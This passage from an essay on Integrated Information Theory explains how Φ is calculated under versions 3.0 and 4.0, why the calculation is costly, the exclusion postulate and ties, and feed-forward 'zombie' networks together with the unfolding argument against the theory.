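Version 3.0 uses one-way cuts, which divide the elements into two groups and replace the connections from one group to the other with noise, but leave the connections in the opposite direction intact. Oizumi and colleagues illustrate the reason with a company's board of directors. An employee who transcribes its meetings depends on what the board does, but he is not part of the board if he cannot influence it. A two-way cut would sever the connections to the employee and make him and the board look integrated. A one-way cut of the connections from the employee to the board changes nothing, because there are none, so Φ is zero.

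Three gates allow six one-way cuts, and the least damaging one removes the connections from A and B to C. C then has no causes in the network, so the concept of C disappears. The concepts of BC and ABC also disappear, because neither is irreducible without C's causes. The concept of AB disappears because its only irreducible effect was on C. The concepts of A and B remain unchanged, since these two gates still affect each other and receive input from C.

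To calculate Φ, Oizumi and colleagues extend the earth mover's distance from probabilities to concepts. What moves is now φ, and the cost is the amount of φ times the distance it travels through the space. The φ of a destroyed concept moves to the null concept, and a concept that stays where it is with the same φ costs nothing. For this cut, Φ is the sum of the last four rows of the table:

Φ = (1/4 × 1) + (1/4 × 1) + (1/3 × 5/4) + (1/2 × 2) ≈ 1.92

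PyPhi finds the same cut and value. Here the calculation is conceptual information minus the contributions of A and B. A cut that only weakened or shifted a concept would require a longer calculation, because some of the concept's φ would move to a new position.

In version 2.0, Φ was the length of a single arrow, but in 3.0 every concept that the cut damages contributes to it. Krohn and Ostwald object that this mixes the *quantity* of experience with its *quality*, which the theory is supposed to keep apart. Φ measures quantity, but it depends on where the concepts lie, which is supposed to determine quality. They propose adding up the φ values and ignoring the distances, which gives conceptual information of 1.67 for this network. The choice between tied purviews would then also not affect the total. The objection seems fair to me, since nothing in the postulates implies that a concept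 should count for more because it lies further from the null concept.

### What the calculation costs

This example has seven mechanisms, each with seven past and seven future purviews, which makes 98 repertoires. Each repertoire has its own set of cuts, and the investigator must also recalculate the constellation for each of the six one-way cuts of the network. Ten elements would have about two million repertoires and 1,022 one-way cuts. Finding the set of elements with the highest Φ also requires repeating the calculation for the smaller sets inside the network. Oizumi and colleagues wrote in 2014 that the full analysis was unfeasible for more than about a dozen elements.

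Software has made the calculation easier to run but has not removed this limit. Mayner, Marshall and colleagues (2018) estimate in *PyPhi* that the running time grows in proportion to n × 53ⁿ for n elements, so each added element multiplies it by more than 50 in the worst case. On 32 processor cores, rings of three, five and seven noisy majority gates took about 1 second, 16 seconds and 2.75 hours. Mayner and colleagues put the practical limit at 10 to 12 elements.

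PyPhi has some exact shortcuts, such as skipping purviews that are reducible because of missing connections. It also has approximations. One considers only the cuts that isolate a single element, which reduces the computation time for seven gates to about 38 minutes but can overestimate Φ. Another ignores any new concepts that a cut creates, and can overestimate or underestimate Φ.

Researchers can therefore study many small networks but not a large one. *Evaluating Approximations and Heuristic Measures of Integrated Information* reports Φ for 2,032 random networks of three to six elements, with averages of 0.015 for three elements and 0.39 for six. The OR–AND–XOR network is far more integrated than the average three-element network, so it illustrates the theory well but is not typical.

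Besides its size, a brain is difficult to analyze because nobody can set it to each of its possible states in turn, and nobody knows which units and time steps to use. Researchers can record its activity instead, but Mayner and colleagues warn that transition probabilities estimated from recordings may violate the assumptions of the calculation, such as the assumption that elements influence one another only from one time step to the next. *Collapse of local circuit integrated information Φ during NREM sleep* applies the current version of Φ to local circuits in the sleeping brain, which does not give a value for the whole brain.

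Experiments on whole brains therefore test either proxies for Φ, such as the complexity of the brain's response to a magnetic pulse, or predictions that proponents derive from IIT and assumptions about anatomy. The largest test of such predictions was the Cogitate collaboration's comparison of IIT with global neuronal workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports recordings of brain activity from 256 people looking at clearly visible images. Some areas at the back of the brain stayed active for as long as the image was on screen, as IIT predicted, but the sustained synchronisation it predicted between posterior areas did not appear. The results also challenged the workspace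 theory.

The missing synchronisation counts against IIT's account of how the cortex supports experience. It is much weaker evidence against the calculation, because no one derived the prediction by computing Φ for the cortex. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that proponents could revise the proposed biology and keep the mathematics. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes plans for further tests of the two theories in non-human primates and mice.

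### What version 4.0 replaced

Version 4.0 keeps the general method of perturbing a system, cutting it and looking for what is most irreducible, but changes what the investigator measures. Albantakis and colleagues replace the earth mover's distance with a measure called *intrinsic difference*. For a possible effect, it is

p × log₂(p / q)

where p is the probability of the effect given the mechanism's present state, and q is its probability if that state were random. The logarithm measures how much the mechanism raises the probability of the effect. Multiplying by p reduces the value when the mechanism spreads its influence over many possible outcomes.

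The formula applies to one state at a time, so a mechanism now specifies the single cause state and the single effect state with the highest values, rather than a whole distribution. For gate A's effect on B, "on" gives 1/2 × log₂(2), or 0.5, and "off" gives a negative number, so A specifies that B will be on.

This can change which concepts belong to the structure. Version 4.0 calls concepts *distinctions* and keeps only those that agree with the cause and effect states of the whole system. From state 100, the network always goes to 001, in which B is off. The distinction of gate A would therefore drop out of the structure of ABC, although the corresponding concept survived the cut in version 3.0.

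The new version also adds *relations*, whereas version 3.0 linked concepts only by their positions in the space. Two distinctions are related when their causes or effects involve the same elements in the same state. For example, B being off and C being off each make it more likely that A will be off next, so their effects overlap. Albantakis and colleagues use such overlaps to explain how the contents of an experience are bound together, as when a body is *on* a bed.

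Φ is now the sum of the φ values of all the distinctions and relations. This definition uses no distances in a space of concepts and resembles what Krohn and Ostwald proposed in 2016. Φ also no longer determines which set of elements is conscious. Before working out any distinctions, the investigator chooses that set using φₛ, a separate quantity that measures how irreducible the cause and effect states of the whole system are.

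## Which systems count as conscious, and does exclusion give a single answer?

Under the exclusion postulate, only the set of elements with the highest Φ among all the sets that overlap it is a complex, and only a complex has experience. The OR–AND–XOR network has a Φ of 1.92, for example, but it is not conscious if a pair of gates inside it or a larger network containing it has a higher Φ.

The set with the highest Φ can change with the network's state. Krohn and Ostwald compared the candidates in this network using their simpler version of Φ. In state 100, the whole trio has the highest value, 1.33. In state 000, the trio has 0.58, while gates A and C alone have 1, so gate B belongs to the conscious set in state 100 but not in state 000. To assess A and C, the investigator holds B at its actual state, which is off. An OR gate with one input off copies the other input, and so does an XOR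 gate, so A and C copy each other.

Version 2.0 would have allowed both the pair and the trio, because its definition of a complex let a less integrated set enclose a more integrated one. In the modular network described earlier, Balduzzi and Tononi called the modules "main complexes", but the less integrated whole was also a complex. One element could belong to several complexes, and in 2009 they accepted that the same mechanism could then contribute to two qualia.

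### How a network condenses

Oizumi and colleagues show the effect of the new rule by placing ABC in a network of twelve elements, A to L. Elements H to L cannot join any complex, because they lack inputs or outputs or lie on a one-way chain. F and G connect only to each other. ABCDE is integrated as a whole and has a small Φ, but ABC has a larger one. ABC is therefore the major complex, and it excludes ABCDE and every other set that shares an element with it. The leftover elements D and E form a minor complex, and F and G form another, so the network contains three separate subjects. ABC and DE still influence each other, but those interactions are not part of any subject's experience.

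The same thing happens in a ring of three modules, each made of a COPY gate and an AND gate. All six gates together are integrated, but each module has a higher Φ than the whole, so each module is a separate complex with two concepts. Five OR gates that all connect to one another form a single complex, but its five concepts are identical and its Φ is low. Five majority gates with different connections have 30 of the 31 possible concepts and a high Φ. Four COPY gates can form a complex even when they are all off, so activity is not necessary either.

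Oizumi and colleagues expect a healthy human brain to have one dominant complex in the cortex, with many small ones around it. Some of the small ones might carry out tasks that psychologists usually call unconscious, such as judging the meaning of a word the person does not report seeing. Oizumi and colleagues would call such processing "paraconscious", meaning conscious alongside the person who is speaking. They leave open whether an octopus, which has many neurons in its arms, is one subject or several.

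Exclusion also applies to scale. One can describe a brain in terms of molecules, neurons or groups of neurons, and in steps of a millisecond or a second. In 3.0 the complex exists only at the spatial and temporal grain where Φ is highest. Oizumi and colleagues assume that the gates and time steps in their examples are already at that grain, and they list finding it as unfinished work.

That search also seems to need a rule limiting which elements can be grouped into one unit. In 2008, Balduzzi and Tononi considered two components with 2ⁿ possible outputs each, one copying the other. The components appear to integrate n bits. But they may consist of n pairs of on/off elements, with no connections between pairs, in which case each pair integrates 1 bit and the whole integrates none. Balduzzi and Tononi concluded that the description in terms of these elements was correct. Without a rule on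 grouping, choosing the grain with the highest value would seem to favour the description they rejected.

### Why only one?

The 2014 argument for exclusion is that causes should not be multiplied beyond necessity. It concerns single mechanisms, such as a neuron. Applied to systems, it means that gate A should not play the same causal role in two subjects at once.

This argument is weaker for systems than for neurons. Version 3.0 already lets the overlapping sets A, AB and ABC contribute concepts to one structure because each has a different causal role. The systems ABC and ABCDE also have different causes and effects, so it is unclear why overlap is forbidden between them. The exclusion axiom does not rule out a second subject in the same brain.

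Exclusion also makes a subject's existence depend on its surroundings. Suppose an engineer gradually strengthens the links between ABC and DE until ABCDE has slightly more Φ than ABC. A, B and C might still affect one another exactly as before, but a single five-element subject would replace the separate subjects ABC and DE. Weakening the links a little would bring the two old subjects back. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that an experience is an *intrinsic* property of a complex, because whether ABC is a complex depends partly on D and E.

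A defender can point to split-brain patients. If cutting the fibres between the hemispheres turns one subject into two, then connecting two brains well enough should at some point turn two subjects into one. This makes merging plausible, but it doesn't make sudden merging plausible, because the surgeon cuts about 200 million fibres, whereas in the example an arbitrarily small change is enough.

### When the calculation ties

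Even when exclusion clearly selects one set, version 3.0 may not determine what that set experiences. The three-way tie over gate A's core cause leaves A's concept with three possible positions, so the shape of the experience depends on which one the investigator picks. Krohn and Ostwald call this "quale underdetermination". They prefer the smallest purview, but B and C still tie. They suggest choosing B because it contributes more to the causes that are not tied, but they admit that this method will not always break a tie.

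Ties can affect whether a system is conscious. One example is a system of an AND gate and an OR gate that are both off, each with one input from itself and one from the other. The AND gate being off rules out only the past state in which both gates were on. Its possible causes over itself, over the OR gate and over both all have a φ of 1/6. Its effects also tie three ways, as do the OR gate's causes and effects, so the system has 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 possible conceptual structures. Comparing these with the structures that remain after a cut gives 83 different values of Φ, including zero.

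The problem is common in small networks. A three-element model of the cell cycle in yeast has 244 possible values between 0 and 0.83, but the published value is 0.09. Of ten small systems from the literature, only the photodiode described below has a single value, and for three the range includes zero.

The largest-purview rule from 2014 removes many of these ties, including those in the AND–OR pair. It works when every gate has two inputs, because the purview containing both inputs is the only one of its size. With more inputs, tied purviews can be equally large, and the rule fails for three majority gates with three inputs each. PyPhi then keeps whichever purview it reaches first.

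Ties would probably disappear in a brain, where no two connections are exactly alike, but tiny differences would then matter a great deal. If the signal from C to A fails one time in a thousand, the gate is almost unchanged, yet B alone becomes A's core cause and the concept's contribution to conceptual information drops from 0.10 to 0.07.

Krohn and Ostwald's other proposal, to add up φ values and ignore distances, avoids these ties. But in the AND–OR pair, the φ values add up to 5/12 both before and after the least damaging cut, so Φ is zero even though each gate affects the other. The total can also rise after a cut, which would make Φ negative. Treating a mechanism with tied causes as having no concept also gives the AND–OR pair a Φ of zero.

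Ties can also arise in version 4.0, because a mechanism must still specify one cause and one effect. Albantakis and colleagues choose the option that gives the whole system more integrated information, based on their principle that what exists is what exists the most. This is less arbitrary than choosing by purview size, but it relies on the same extra premise as exclusion.

### The photodiode loses its experience, then regains it

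The two versions also disagree about feed-forward systems, in which signals run from inputs to outputs without returning. In the 2008 paper, a small feed-forward tree had a φ of 0.3 bits when silent and 1 bit when every element was firing, and φ grew with size in grid-like feed-forward networks. In the 2009 paper, a photodiode made of a sensor driving a detector had a quale of a single arrow 1 bit long. According to Balduzzi and Tononi, a simple temperature sensor would have exactly the same minimal experience.

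In the 2014 version of the theory, the same kind of device has no experience. The sensor has no cause within the pair and the detector has no effect within it, so the smaller of the cause and effect values is zero for both elements. The same reasoning applies to any feed-forward network, however large. Its first layer has no causes inside the network and its last layer has no effects there, so neither can belong to a complex. Once they are removed, the same argument rules out the next layers.

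In IIT 3.0, a photodiode needs feedback to be conscious. Oizumi and colleagues describe one with a detector, D, and a predictor, P. D receives two light inputs and one input from P, and turns on if at least two of the three are on. P copies D's last state and makes D more sensitive to the next light.

When exactly one light input is on, D turns on only if P was on, so the two elements copy each other, as gates A and C did above. D's state fixes P's past and future states, which would otherwise be equally likely to be on or off. D's concept and P's concept each have a φ of 1/2 and a distance of 1 from the null concept. Any one-way cut destroys both concepts, so Φ = 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. Oizumi and colleagues describe the experience as roughly "it is like this rather than not like this". Nothing in the experience is about light, and a temperature sensor with the same wiring would have the same experience.

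If both light inputs are on, D turns on, and if both are off, D stays off. In either case P makes no difference to D, so Φ is zero. The device is therefore conscious only when exactly one light input is on.

### Same behaviour, different verdict

If consciousness requires feedback, two systems can behave identically even though only one is conscious. Oizumi and colleagues built such a pair. The first, a recurrent network (one with feedback), has a Φ of 0.76 and 17 concepts in the state shown. They "unfolded" it in time to make the second, a feed-forward network that gives the same outputs for at least four time steps, whichever of the 9⁴ = 6,561 possible input sequences it receives. Chains of extra elements carry past states forward, so later layers can combine them without feedback. The second network needs many more elements and connections, and its Φ is zero. They call it a "zombie", the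 philosophers' term for something that acts like a conscious being but has no experience.

Oizumi and colleagues conclude that behaviour is an unreliable guide to consciousness in machines. They argue that if behaviour were the standard, it would be hard to deny consciousness to a phone assistant that answers difficult questions while granting it to a patient who can barely follow an object with his eyes. They also think evolution would favour integrated systems, which can do the same work with fewer units and less wiring. In 2024 Findlay and colleagues extended the argument to conventional computers. They argued that under IIT, a computer could simulate a conscious system exactly without having its experience.

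The unconscious twin does not have to be larger. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes two networks of four elements each. In the recurrent network, each element turns on if an odd number of the other three were on, with some random errors. The input is the starting state of element 1, and the output is its state two steps later. Over those two steps, element 1's starting state returns to it by three routes, while the starting state of each other element reaches it by two. Pairs cancel in an odd-or-even count, so only element 1's own starting state affects the output. Without errors, the output would always match the input; errors reduce the probability of a match to 0.578. In the feed-forward network, each element copies the previous one with errors, and two copying steps give the same probability. The recurrent network has a φ of 0.28 bits, and the feed-forward network has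 a φ of zero. This equivalence covers only one input and one output, so it is much narrower than the 2014 one.

*Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* (2019) presents a closer match, in which two systems go through the same sequence of internal states under different labels. In the copying pair from the first section, for example, states 00 and 11 stay the same, while 01 and 10 alternate. Another pair has elements U and V, where U always keeps its state and V flips whenever U is on. This pair also has two states that stay the same and two that alternate. But V never affects U, so the pair's Φ is zero, while the copying pair has a Φ of 1. The 2019 paper questions whether physical feedback is the right way to interpret the unity of experience. A defender can answer that the labels stand for real components, which are wired differently in the two pairs.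 *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) accepts that systems with the same global dynamics can differ in integrated information.

### The unfolding argument

In *The unfolding argument*, Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) used such pairs to argue against IIT and every other theory that identifies consciousness with a causal structure. Scientists learn about other people's experience from what those people say and do. The theory of computation shows that a feed-forward network can reproduce the behaviour of a recurrent one. If such a network replaced a person's brain, it would give the same answers in every experiment. If those answers are good evidence of consciousness, the feed-forward network is conscious and IIT is false. If they are not, experiments cannot support IIT. Doerig and colleagues conclude that such theories are "either false or outside the realm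 of science".

Critics have disputed the premise that only behaviour counts, because researchers also record brain activity, and the twins would look quite different in a scanner. If tests could not use brain measurements, almost every theory of consciousness would face the same problem. *Falsification and consciousness* (2020) makes a similar point about tests in general. A test compares the experience a theory predicts from the brain with the experience a researcher infers from reports. If the two can vary independently, one can always imagine a system with the same reports and a different prediction, which would falsify the theory. If they can't, no result could falsify it. This is a real difficulty for IIT and for many of its rivals.

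*When philosophical nuance matters* objects to the idea of function behind the argument. Doerig and colleagues compare systems only by their inputs and outputs. A more detailed description of function can include how a system's parts work together, and by that description the twins function differently. IIT also allows a system made of other materials to be conscious if it has the right abstract structure, so the theory is closer to functionalism than the argument implies.

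Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, reply that IIT gives experience no causal power. The twin reports a toothache in the same words but doesn't have one, so the ache seems to play no part in producing the words. But IIT takes its axioms from what people report about their own experience. They argue that if experience does not shape those reports, accepting IIT undermines the basis for its axioms.

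The first step of that reply does not follow. In the recurrent system, IIT identifies the experience with a causal structure that helps to produce the report. That structure still contributes even if another could have produced the same report, just as a match can light a candle that a lighter would also have lit. The point about evidence is stronger. Either twin would give the same sincere-sounding report, so no experiment on the unfolded twin could show whether it is conscious. Experiments on ordinary people can still count against IIT, as the missing synchronisation in the Cogitate study did, but they test its predictions about human brains. Its conclusion about the twin still rests on the postulates.
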